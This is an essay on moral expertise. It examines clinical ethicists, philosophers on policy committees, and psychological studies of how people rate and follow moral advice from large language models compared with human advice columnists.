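Shea has three main objections to relying on consensus. The first is that consensus isn't neutral, although its defenders often recommend it as a way to avoid taking sides in a society with many moral outlooks. For example, the near-absolute right to refuse treatment gives personal autonomy more weight than some moral and religious traditions do.

He also thinks that consultants who rely on consensus fail to address the real moral question. In one of his examples, a patient will never regain consciousness. The doctor wants to withdraw life support, and the hospital's policy classes life support in such cases as inappropriate. The family believes that life is good even without consciousness. A consultant who applies the policy will say that the doctor may stop, but won't have given the family any reason to think they are mistaken. Adams similarly says that people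 in hospitals who argue about such cases usually disagree about whether the policy is right, rather than about what it says.

Shea's last objection is that some people consult an ethicist because they want to do the right thing, whatever the conventions are. If the ethicist can only tell them about the conventions, they don't get the help they came for, and they may not realise it.

Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, who were among the main contributors to ASBH's standards, defend the approach that Shea criticises. They say that patients keep their political right to live by their own moral views even if those views are false. A consultant therefore usually has to work out who should be allowed to decide, not which view is closest to the truth. Aulisio gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. He says it is not the consultant's role to try to convince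 the patient that his beliefs are false, because patients, like everyone else involved, have "a right to be wrong!" Jonathan Moreno, another bioethicist, traces this approach to liberal political thought, which aims to manage deep disagreements without violence.

Shea thinks this leaves defenders of consensus with a dilemma. If the right to be wrong is a moral right, they are relying on the kind of moral truth they had set aside. If it is only a legal or political right, consultation isn't really about morality.

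Their best reply is to accept that it is a moral right. People with very different religions can agree that a competent adult should control what happens to his body, even if they disagree about what he should choose. This is a good moral position, and it allows Ruth to tell the surgeon that he must not operate while taking no view on whether the man with gangrene is right to refuse.

The reply is weaker in the case of the unconscious patient. Her family and her doctor both claim the authority to decide, so asking who should decide only restates their disagreement. The hospital needs a policy for such cases, and a fair procedure is better than letting the more stubborn side win. But the policy may still be wrong, and the family are entitled to know that the hospital is following a policy and has not discovered what their relative's life is worth.

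Shea would like consultants to say openly which kind of ethics they offer. He suggests that those who offer only convention might call themselves "values counselors" or "conflict mediators", but he would prefer them to discuss the moral questions as well. They certainly could, and someone with Ruth's training would do it well. Shea's argument shows that some patients and families need moral truth, but it doesn't show that ethicists are especially good at finding it.

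### Does experience improve judgement?

Ruth may have learned more than rules in her ten years as a consultant. McClimans and Slowther (2016), in *Moral expertise in the clinic*, argue that expert judgement in medicine and science also depends on experience and values. Doctors who have seen different patients may diagnose the same symptoms differently, and some are quicker than others to prescribe antibiotics. Scientists who assess an anthrax vaccine for soldiers must decide how much uncertainty about its long-term effects to accept, and their answer may depend on whether they think the war is legitimate. We still call these doctors and scientists experts, so McClimans and Slowther conclude that disagreement among ethicists doesn't rule out moral expertise, provided that ethicists are open about the values and experience behind their advice.

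This is a good answer to people who think experts must all agree. But McClimans and Slowther also say that expertise is less about "getting it right" than about making recommendations whose basis is explicit. A consultant could be completely open about her values and still give bad advice. McClimans and Slowther leave open what clinical ethicists have mastered, and they offer no evidence that experience makes ethicists' verdicts more accurate.

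Ruth's experience probably helps her with the facts on which verdicts depend. She will have met patients who swore they could never live with one leg and later changed their minds, and others who never did. She may have learned to tell a settled refusal from a frightened one, as Daniel can. But as we saw with independent checks, events can correct only her predictions, not the weight she gives to autonomy.

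The draft acknowledges that the field hasn't yet established outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable. It cites research linking consultations to greater satisfaction among families and staff and to shorter hospital stays. But a family can be satisfied with the wrong decision, and a hospital can shorten a stay by pressing the patient to give up treatment too soon.

Suppose Ruth then leaves the hospital to advise a company on whether to sell surveillance software to a police force. Her philosophical training and mediation skills would still be useful, but her knowledge of surrogates and feeding tubes would not, nor would most of what she has learned about how patients behave. In Agich's terms, she would be off the trail and have to rely on the map.

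Her habits might even mislead her. One of the German interviewees described an open-door policy that allowed psychiatric patients to leave the ward and call the emergency services, who then had to bring them back. The ambulance crews complained that this kept them from more urgent calls. When the researchers asked a long-serving member of an ethics service about such problems, she said that for her the patient always comes first, and that she wasn't sure the question was an ethical one. But whether one patient's freedom justifies a delay in reaching another is clearly a moral question. Putting the patient first is usually good advice at the bedside, where someone who refuses treatment, like the man with gangrene, endangers only himself, but it would be poor advice for someone deciding whether to quarantine a man with an infectious disease.

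## What goes wrong when the two are confused in judging ethicists?

Suppose a health ministry asks Ruth, a philosopher, to join a committee that will decide who gets a scarce new vaccine first. The other members are doctors, economists and a retired judge, and the chair introduces Ruth as "our expert in ethics". She says that people in their eighties should come first. One of the economists, who has no firm view of his own, decides that this is her subject and votes with her.

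He is reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Ruth is an expert in ethics.
2. We should believe experts about matters within their field.
3. What is right is a matter within the field of ethics.
4. Therefore, we should believe Ruth about what is right.

The economist would sensibly reason the same way about the doctors' estimates of how well the vaccine works. But in Ruth's case, the argument uses "expert in ethics" in two senses. His evidence for the first premise is her doctorate and publications, which show expertise in ethical theory. If the phrase means that, the second premise only justifies believing her about ethical theory. To reach the conclusion, he needs the phrase to mean someone with expertise in moral verdicts. The conclusion then follows, but her doctorate no longer shows that the first premise is true.

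Logicians call this mistake equivocation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, draws a distinction that helps explain why it is so easy to make. The primary questions in a field are the ones its researchers most want to answer. The secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Goldman concedes that there may also be a weak sense, in which knowing the answers to the secondary questions is enough. Who should get the vaccine first is a primary question, and what Kantians have said about rationing is a secondary one. The economist has good evidence that Ruth is an expert in the weak sense, but he treats her as an expert in the strong sense.

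Confusing the two kinds of expertise does little harm in many fields. A doctor who knows every trial of an antibiotic will usually know whether it works, but ethics has no comparable way to test its claims.

The economist could repair his argument by adding the premise that, on questions like this one, people with expertise in ethical theory are more likely to be right than the person they are advising. Singer and Lohmar argue for something close to this, and Niv thinks it inconsistent to credit philosophers with better understanding but deny them better judgement. So the economist may be right to vote with Ruth, but he needs a reason other than her publications to believe the extra premise.

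Ruth also has to be compared with him, since a thoughtful economist may already judge better than most people. And judging better than most people isn't enough if she is still wrong more often than not, as in Lohmar's imaginary society of biased judges.

### How a committee comes to defer

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *Explicit Methodologies for Normative Evaluation in Public Policy*, argues that a policy committee with only one philosopher may mistake her opinion for "what justice or morality demands". When he served on a climate policy committee, he found that ideas philosophers consider basic were new to his colleagues, such as the idea that emissions matter only for their effects on people's wellbeing. He argues that a lone philosopher on such a committee will probably win agreement whatever her view is. If she doesn't keep saying that a view is controversial, the other members will assume that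 philosophers generally accept it. Even if she does say so, she has spent years learning to defend positions, and the other members haven't learned to find flaws in them.

Goldman describes a way of choosing between experts that makes this worse. If one expert can answer every point her opponent makes, while the opponent can't answer hers, a listener who can't follow the details may still reasonably infer that she knows more, and so that her conclusion is more likely to be true. Goldman warns that polish can mislead listeners. In ethics, winning the exchange is good evidence of expertise in ethical theory, but even when the winner does know more, the economist has not justified the inference that she is more likely to be right.

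It also matters how Ruth was chosen for the committee. Mintz-Woo points out that an official who invites a climate scientist will hear much the same account of global warming whichever one he picks. An official who invites a philosopher might get a consequentialist, a Kantian or a virtue ethicist, and usually won't know which. Suppose the ministry had instead invited Ruth's equally learned colleague, who thinks that people in their fifties should come first. The economist's argument would have required him to believe that. If both had been on the committee, it would have required him to believe two people who contradict each other.

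### The opposite mistake

The retired judge is less impressed by Ruth. He has read that order and wording sway philosophers' verdicts much as they sway other people's, and he argues:

1. Nobody has shown that ethicists reach better moral verdicts than other people.
2. Therefore, ethicists have nothing to offer a committee that has a moral decision to make.

Even if we accept the premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the judge assumes that better verdicts are all an ethicist could offer. He wouldn't assume this about other advisers. An accountant can tell a charity that its plans will cost more than it has, without being any better than the trustees at deciding which of its projects matters most.

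Mintz-Woo gives a good example of what a philosopher can offer in the same way. People who look at one moral theory in isolation may reject it for an unwelcome implication without realising that all its rivals share it. Suppose the judge objects to Ruth's proposal because some people will die whom the vaccine would have saved. That is true of every way of distributing a vaccine when there isn't enough for everyone. Once Ruth points this out, the judge can see that she is right without trusting her moral judgement, and he can stop counting those deaths against her proposal in particular.

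The judge may also be concluding that ethicists are no better because nobody has shown that they are. The experiments he has read about can't be used to work out how often either group is right, so he has no more evidence that Ruth's verdicts are ordinary than the economist has that they are exceptional.

A better argument for his view is that helping people reason from bad premises can lead them to worse verdicts. If the committee started from the belief that old people's lives don't matter, Ruth's help in applying it consistently would be harmful. But this is a reason to examine the committee's premises, and Ruth can help with that too, by showing what else they imply.

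### What to take on Ruth's word

Suppose the doctors give the committee two estimates. Giving 1,000 doses to people in their eighties would prevent ten deaths, and the people saved would live another eight years on average. Giving the same doses to people in their fifties would prevent three deaths, and those people would live another thirty years. The first policy saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (90 against 80).

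Ruth then writes a short report, which contains the following seven sentences. The report is invented, but real ones mix similar claims.

| Sentence | Type of claim | Can the committee take Ruth's word for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The vaccine is safest for the young, so they should get it first" is not a valid argument. | Logic | Yes |
| 2. If we count years of life rather than lives, people in their fifties will come before people in their eighties. | What a position implies | Yes, if the doctors' estimates are right |
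| 3. Counting years would also put some disabled people lower on the list, because they have shorter life expectancies. | A known cost of a position | Yes, though not for how much it matters |
| 4. Philosophers disagree about whether to count lives or years. | The state of the debate | Yes |
| 5. The ministry's guidelines forbid us to rank people by disability. | Established standards | Yes, if she knows the guidelines |
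| 6. It is unfair to rank people by how many years they have left. | Moral premise | No |
| 7. We should therefore offer the vaccine to people in their eighties first. | Moral verdict | No |

As with Ruth's analysis of the ventilator case, people who reject her verdict can still check the first five sentences, so the committee can rely on her for these much as it relies on the doctors. A lawyer might be a better source for sentence 5, and the economist could look it up.

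On the third sentence, the committee can take Ruth's word that counting years has this effect on disabled people, and that critics regard it as a serious objection. But whether it is serious enough to rule the policy out is a moral question, and people can disagree about such questions even when they agree on what a view implies. Chris Croy, the student who gave away a kidney, accepted an implication of Singer's principle that John Arthur had offered as a reason to reject it.

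Sentence 6 is the easiest to misread, because it appears among statements of fact and sounds like one. If Ruth had written "many philosophers think it unfair", the committee could believe her. Without "many philosophers think", she is making a moral claim, and her training doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The "therefore" in sentence 7 is a claim about logic, so other philosophers can check it, and it is wrong. Even if ranking people by the years they have left is unfair, it doesn't follow that the oldest should come first, because a lottery would also avoid that unfairness. Ruth needs another premise, such as that the committee should save as many lives as it can. Her colleague, who isn't on the committee, would have noticed this at once.

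The committee need not reject sentences 6 and 7 on these grounds, but it does need further support for them. Members might accept Ruth's premises after thinking about them, or they might have independent grounds for trusting her judgement on such questions. Pykett et al. (2026), in *Ethics policy advisory ecosystems enhancing operative, discursive and adaptive capacities*, make a similar point by distinguishing "ethics advice" from "ethical advice". Advice can draw on knowledge of ethics without settling on the one right course.

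### Showing people the costs

Mintz-Woo bases his account of philosophers' role on claims like the first four. He thinks philosophers should work out what each serious moral theory implies and explain this in terms the public can follow. People can then compare whole "baskets" of theories and implications, and each decide which to accept in light of their own values. He has in mind articles and radio programmes that explain, for example, how caring about pleasure bears on what we eat.

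Mintz-Woo contrasts this with a proposal from the political philosopher Avner de Shalit, who wants philosophers to ask ordinary people for their views, perhaps by talking to strangers on a bus about immigration, and to use the answers in building their own theories. Mintz-Woo objects that the philosopher still makes the final judgement. She may discard a view because she finds it implausible or because the person expressed it badly. He would rather let philosophers do the groundwork and leave the final judgement to the public.

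This role requires only expertise in ethical theory. If all goes well, people will understand what they are choosing. Mintz-Woo doesn't claim they will choose correctly, and he expects them to keep disagreeing.

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse thought it would be absurd to ask for moral advice from someone who admitted that she didn't know which moral theory was true. That complaint is fair if the person asking wants a verdict, but less fair if they want to know whether their own view has consequences they couldn't accept. An ethicist can answer that second question just as well without knowing which theory is true.

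A more awkward problem is that philosophers choose which implications to publicise. Ruth could mislead the committee without writing anything false, by listing four bad implications of counting years and only one of counting lives. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers' values probably differ from the public's, but he suspects that working out a theory in detail makes it look more ridiculous to those who already reject it. He admits this is a guess, and it applies best to people who already have firm views, which the economist doesn't.

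Mintz-Woo therefore recommends a stricter role for philosophers in committees. They should set out a broad range of positions and say where these agree on the policy in question and where they don't. The ethicist Frances Kamm thinks a philosopher should report other views but then argue for the one she believes, because she is not the other philosophers' "agent". Mintz-Woo replies that a philosopher who does this is honest about the disagreement, but the committee is still just as likely to be persuaded by whichever philosopher happens to be there.

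Suppose every position on Ruth's list implies that nurses on infectious-disease wards should get the vaccine before healthy office workers of the same age. If one of those positions is correct, so is the verdict, and Ruth can give it without knowing which position that is. The committee need only assume that the correct position is somewhere on the list. That is much easier to believe than that Ruth has found it, though a profession that shares a prejudice could leave it off. Looking for agreement won't help the committee choose between people in their fifties and people in their eighties, because the positions disagree about that.

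### Deferring to moral experts

Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to get moral matters right, and asks whether politicians should defer to such people. His question therefore applies only to advisers with expertise in knowing what is right, not to those with expertise only in ethical theory. Elster finds it plausible that training in moral argument makes people more reliable, as Singer holds, but he also mentions practical experience, empathy and imagination as possible sources. On his definition, Daniel, the surgical nurse, could be a moral expert and Ruth might not be.

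A politician can assess an expert's arguments for herself, or she can defer, which means adopting the verdict because the expert holds it. Singer thought that expert advice was no threat to democracy as long as politicians were free to reject it. Elster replies that some moral arguments are too complex for politicians to assess, at least in the time they have. A minister might understand a report after six months of background reading, but she may have to decide this week. If she can't follow the argument and believes that the expert is more likely to be right, she can reject the advice only by accepting a greater risk of error.

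Deferring has a drawback too, because it gives the expert more influence than other citizens have over a question that citizens should settle as equals. Elster doesn't think deferring to engineers has this drawback. Voters have a say in whether a shorter drive to work is worth the risk of a bridge collapsing, but they don't decide how likely it is to collapse.

Elster thinks the expert can't avoid the problem by saying only what follows from the politician's own values, because those values are usually too vague and too numerous to settle the matter. He cites Norway's biotechnology act, which lists principles including respect for human dignity and personal integrity, and norms "relating to our western cultural heritage". Nobody could work out a policy on stem cells from that list without making further moral judgements. Similarly, if the minister tells Ruth to "save as much life as possible",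 Ruth has to decide whether to count lives or years of life. If she quietly picks one and reports the result as what the minister's values imply, the minister will be deferring to her on a moral question without knowing it.

This is a serious difficulty for Mintz-Woo's account too, but he has a good answer. Ruth can give the minister both interpretations, with the consequences of each, and ask which she meant. The minister may also want to revise her values when she sees their consequences, which Elster regards as part of sound moral reasoning. But Ruth can't make the choice for the minister and present it as a matter of logic.

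Elster himself proposes that governments must justify their policies with reasons that citizens can understand. If an argument is too complex for the minister, it is probably too complex for many citizens, so she shouldn't base a policy on it and doesn't need to defer. One objection is that this will sometimes mean choosing a worse policy. Elster replies that in a democratic community, a policy that the government can't justify to everyone doesn't count as the best one.

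That reply seems too convenient. Suppose the ranking everyone understands would lead to fifty more deaths than one whose justification takes a technical argument about risk. The fifty people's families could reasonably say that the second ranking was better and that the ministry should have tried harder to explain it. More plausibly, being understandable is one important merit of a policy, which ministers have to weigh against others. Ministers would then still have to choose between deferring to their adviser and risking a mistake, but only if they have some reason to think the adviser's verdicts are better than their own.

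### Obeying a committee without believing it

Many people follow ethicists' decisions without settling which kind of expertise ethicists have. If a research ethics committee turns down a scientist's study, she can't go ahead with it, even if she is sure the committee is wrong. Dowding, in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, argues that such committees have "governance authority" rather than "content authority". We give an expert content authority when we accept what she says because she knows more than we do. We give a body governance authority because someone has to apply the rules or coordinate what people do, as an examination board does in a university.

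Dowding applies this to three types of body. Government commissions advise on legislation, but ministers can ignore their advice. Committees in hospitals and universities interpret rules that others have written. Commercial advisers help companies stay within the law and industry norms. All three need technical knowledge and familiarity with the relevant rules, and a member trained in ethical theory may be useful. None of them needs expertise in moral verdicts for its authority. The scientist who abandons her study is complying with the committee's decision, which doesn't require her to agree with it.

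Dowding also denies that we should ever give anyone content authority on moral questions, which is harder to defend. He discusses a story by the philosopher David Enoch in which the narrator tends to support his country's wars when they begin and is ashamed of this a few weeks later. His colleague Alon opposes each war from the first day, for the reasons the narrator eventually accepts. When another war breaks out, the narrator again thinks it is justified, and he has to cast the deciding vote on paying for it. Enoch thinks the narrator should defer to Alon.

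Dowding agrees about the vote, but says that the narrator is relying on Alon's cool head rather than on any superior moral knowledge. In his view, the narrator knows only that Alon is good at predicting what the narrator will think once he has calmed down. Dowding is right about the evidence, because the narrator judges Alon by his own later opinions and so has no independent check. But if those later opinions are better than his first reactions, as the narrator believes, then Alon is more often right about wars at the time of the vote, and so has expertise in moral verdicts, even if it comes only from staying calm.

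The story gives us little reason to trust ethicists in particular, though. The narrator trusts Alon because of what Alon said about earlier wars, and we never learn whether Alon has read any moral philosophy. Similarly, the economist would have some reason to vote with Ruth on the vaccine if he had served with her before and had at first disagreed with her, but had come to share her view each time after thinking it over. He would have the same reason if she had never studied moral philosophy.

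## Does AI advice that people rate highly show moral expertise?

Enoch's narrator could go by Alon's record, but most people who ask a chatbot a moral question have no such record to go by, so they judge the answer by whether it seems good. Since 2023, psychologists have asked thousands of people to judge advice from large language models this way, usually alongside a human's answer to the same question, and participants have rated the models' advice very highly.

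These experiments measure **perceived expertise**, which is how expert an adviser seems to people rating the advice. Perceived expertise may be a sign of expertise in moral verdicts, but an adviser can have either without the other. Suppose the surgeon passes round two unsigned notes about the man with gangrene. In one, Daniel writes, "Don't operate. He knows what he's turning down." In the other, Ruth's learned colleague writes four balanced paragraphs, sympathising with the wife and taking the son's view seriously, and concludes that the surgeon should operate. Many readers would find the second note more thoughtful and more trustworthy, even though Daniel's verdict is the right one.

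### Students, columnists and chatbots

In one of the first experiments, Howe, Fay and colleagues (*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, 2023) took fifty questions from ten well-known advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, more complete and more empathetic.

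Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied moral evaluations rather than advice in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five acts did harm, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with the first answer they got from GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. Then 286 American adults (299 according to the abstract) compared the answers without knowing that a computer had produced half of them.

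Across the ten pairs, participants on average sided with GPT-4's answer about two more times than with the student's, and found it the more intelligent one about three more times. They also rated its author as fairer, more trustworthy and a better person, though no more compassionate. Only seven people guessed that an AI was involved. After the researchers told them that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time.

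Beating a few sentences by beginners in philosophy doesn't show that GPT-4 rivals ethicists. The article prints one pair of answers, about the robbery, and both call the act wrong. The student objects to the robber's intentions, while GPT-4's answer mentions the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Because the verdicts are the same, they can't explain why people preferred GPT-4's answer here.

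*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, with a much stronger human competitor, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people recruited online rated advice from both on fifty dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

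Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also compared a model with Appiah, but they included raters who know the subject. They used twenty of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so his answers couldn't have been in its training data, whereas they point out that some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' study may have been in GPT-4o's. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that readers would not choose between two obviously different styles. Terwiesch and Meincke had already described the pilot study in a 2023 working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*

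The 187 participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and an expert panel of 18 academics and clergy, one of whom never responded. None of them knew who had written which advice. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale. The best estimate is that GPT-4's advice rated about a tenth of a point higher than Appiah's. The true difference could favor Appiah, but probably by no more than about a quarter of a point. Other participants chose between the two, and they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The online group chose it 60% of the time, the experts 56% and the students 51%, but only the online group's preference was statistically significant.

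All these results, including the recently published ones, are about older systems. Meincke and colleagues collected their pilot data in autumn 2023. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026, makes a similar comparison using models from the still older GPT-3.5 family. The version can matter a good deal. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Models from 2026 might well earn higher ratings than GPT-4 did, but we would still have to ask whether those ratings show moral expertise.

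### What a rating measures

Someone who rates moral advice has no independent way to check it. If she calls one answer "more correct", her rating shows that the answer was closer to what she already thought, or that it was put well enough to persuade her. She may be right, but she would have given the same rating even if the answer she preferred were wrong.

The *Athenian Mercury*, a London newspaper, published what may have been the world's first advice column in 1691. If a woman had written to ask whether she could leave a husband who beat her, and 900 Londoners of the time had rated two replies, the reply telling her to go home and obey him might easily have been rated higher on every measure, including correctness and trustworthiness.

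*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) shows how closely ratings can follow an adviser's conclusion. In one of the study's everyday dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o write four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the extra money. They did the same for five other dilemmas, and gave each of 189 people in Britain either all the altruistic advice or all the selfish advice.

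People who read the altruistic advice rated its quality at 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read the selfish advice rated it at 39. These ratings didn't depend on whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy. GPT-4o had written all of the advice, so a researcher who asked it for only one kind would have judged it a good or poor moral adviser depending on which kind they requested.

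Perhaps the altruistic advice was better, since a promise to an uncle probably matters more than $100. But we can only say so by making a moral judgement of our own, and people who cared too little about promises would have rated the advice the opposite way just as sincerely.

In a related objection, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgement of online workers, who may be reading quickly, is more reliable than that of Appiah, who has thought about the question at length. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o gave better advice than Appiah. But it doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, since philosophers disagree about whether long study and reflection improve people's moral judgements.

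That disagreement also affects the more modest claim that a model is as good as Appiah. To infer expertise in moral verdicts from the ratings, we would have to assume that advice that seems as good as his is as good, and that he is right more often than most people. His books and university post cannot establish the second assumption, just as Ruth's publications could not establish the same about her.

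### How "perceived" came and went

Dillion and colleagues first posted their study online in 2024 under the title *Large Language Models as Moral Experts? GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance*. In the abstract of that version, they wrote that the results suggested models had "in some respects, achieved a level of moral expertise".

The title of the published version is more modest in two ways. GPT-4o now "rivals" the ethicist instead of outperforming him, and the claim is limited to "perceived moral expertise". Ratings can support that claim by showing that GPT-4o seemed at least as expert as Appiah to 900 people. They can't show who gave the right advice, just as a vote among patients couldn't show which of two doctors had made the right diagnosis.

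Press coverage of the earlier version claimed more than its title did. The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, but the study compared GPT-4o with one columnist and measured people's opinions of the advice. The article does explain that people rated the advice and saw no significant difference in nuance. Neuroscience News gave Aharoni and colleagues' study a similar headline, *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, although its article says only that most people will think the AI's answer is better.

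Researchers can drop the qualification too. Meincke and colleagues state that they measure the quality of advice by how useful people find it and which advice they prefer. Yet they introduce their main experiment by saying "Having established that LLMs can provide high-quality ethical advice", and later say that their results "affirm" that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality. In these passages, "quality" sounds like a property of the advice itself. The economist who voted with Ruth made much the same mistake when he changed what he meant by "expert in ethics" halfway through his argument.

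### Is it only style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) is a response to Aharoni and colleagues' study, published later in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*. It argues that people preferred GPT-4's answers, and rated them higher for virtue and trustworthiness, because of how they were written.

Some details of the original study make this plausible. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students', even after the researchers had asked it for shorter ones. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", but they deliberately left the difference in length because they wanted answers like those people normally get from a chatbot. When they later asked participants how the two sets seemed to differ, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

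Aharoni and colleagues anticipated the problem and called for studies that match the answers more closely. They suggested that researchers might even collect moral responses as illustrations, which have no prose style. But they also argued that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. This seems right. An answer that mentions "personal autonomy" sounds more educated than one that says the robber hurt an innocent man, but it may also identify more precisely what is wrong with threatening someone who escapes unharmed.

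Meincke and colleagues removed some of the difference in style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, and it still did as well as he did. The result therefore doesn't depend on people preferring a chatbot's usual style to a columnist's. Style may still matter, because GPT-4 may have copied the polish that makes Appiah's own advice seem good. Terwiesch acknowledged to Scientific American that the quality of advice is hard to separate from its persuasiveness, since a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

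Garcia and colleagues collected answers to sixty dilemmas from thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, then asked 153 other people whether they agreed with each answer and whether a human or an AI had written it. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected people's guesses about the author, but were not themselves associated with agreement. People agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had.

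In dilemmas like Push, where someone has to kill a person directly to save others, people agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. That model endorsed such killings less often than the human participants did, and the measure of agreement counted the verdict as well as the reasons. Since most people think pushing the hiker is wrong, the model may have scored well by giving the popular answer rather than because of its prose.

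Researchers could separate the influence of the verdict from that of the prose by having one writer make the best case for each verdict. They would then learn which verdict readers prefer when the prose is equally good, but not which verdict is right.

### When people take the advice

People who rate advice highly may still not want it from an AI. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five of Appiah's dilemmas.

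| What people saw | What the researchers asked | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 47% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 54% |

The rise from 27% to 47% does not necessarily show that trust grew, because the experiment compared different people who answered different questions. Someone can think that ChatGPT wrote the more useful reply in front of her and still prefer to take her own troubles to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain part of the rise. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where the researchers work, nevertheless says that the more people are exposed to AI's guidance, the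 more they trust it.

The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label much better. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about 7 in every 100 choices seem to have depended on the label. This needn't be irrational, because a reader who can't check advice for herself may reasonably count a philosopher's name in its favour. But it does mean that the second group's ratings partly reflected Appiah's reputation, so they can't be used to measure what the advice was worth.

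Landes and colleagues studied whether and why advice changes people's minds. In the laptop experiment, people who read selfish advice gave answers more than ten points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated "Frederick Shields" as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both equally. GPT-4o moved people towards opposite answers depending on which side the researchers had told it to take, so if only one answer about the laptop is right, it was persuasive when it was wrong.

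In their second experiment, the researchers gave 490 people a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of them sensible answers to their first questions and the other half ridiculous ones. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the ridiculous version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People thought much less of this version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma, and the researchers found no sign that the ridiculous one changed people's minds any less. These participants had seen AdviceAI's record and largely ignored it, whereas Enoch's narrator was at least using Alon's.

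The third experiment tested whether reasons matter. All 663 participants first gave their own view of a dilemma, and AdviceAI then recommended the selfish option. One group got good reasons for it, such as what the seller could do with another $100. Another group got a neutral summary of the dilemma instead. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

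The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough". In their view, people look for signs that something has gone wrong and, if they find none, move towards the recommendation without being convinced by the argument for it.

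This is a reasonable interpretation, though the good reasons in the experiment were fairly obvious. One was that $300 is more than $200. Such reasons may have added little to what participants already had in mind, and an argument that was new to them might have had more effect. But if participants already knew the reasons, it is even more striking that a recommendation without reasons changed their answers.

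Such a filter catches obvious nonsense but would miss a mistaken moral premise in a well-written paragraph. It might also miss an adviser who contradicts himself from one day to the next. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that an early ChatGPT influenced people's moral judgements even though its advice was inconsistent. Each person who asks sees only one of the answers, so they can't notice the contradiction.

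Aharoni and colleagues drew a similar warning from their results. They doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence, and note that psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy may act on bad advice without questioning it.

### The case for taking the ratings seriously

The best evidence in these studies comes from Meincke and colleagues' panel of academics and clergy. People who have taught ethics or counselled parishioners for years should notice when a reply overlooks an obvious objection or misunderstands what is troubling the person who wrote in. They rated the advice just under 5 out of 7 on average, and gave more than a third of it a 6 or a 7. Their ratings are some evidence that GPT-4 could do much of what a good columnist does, including work that calls for expertise in ethical theory. A larger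 panel would provide stronger evidence. Only eleven experts chose between the two advisers, so the true rate at which such experts prefer GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

Ratings from large numbers of ordinary people might also be evidence of which verdict is right. Suppose that two advisers disagree, and that 900 people each choose between their verdicts independently, with a 60% chance of choosing the right one. The majority will then almost certainly be right, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century, but it will almost certainly be wrong if each person's chance is only 40%. People who grew up with the same moral views also don't choose independently, so the 900th rater may add little to the first hundred. And the argument applies only when the advisers reach different verdicts, which they did not in the robbery case.

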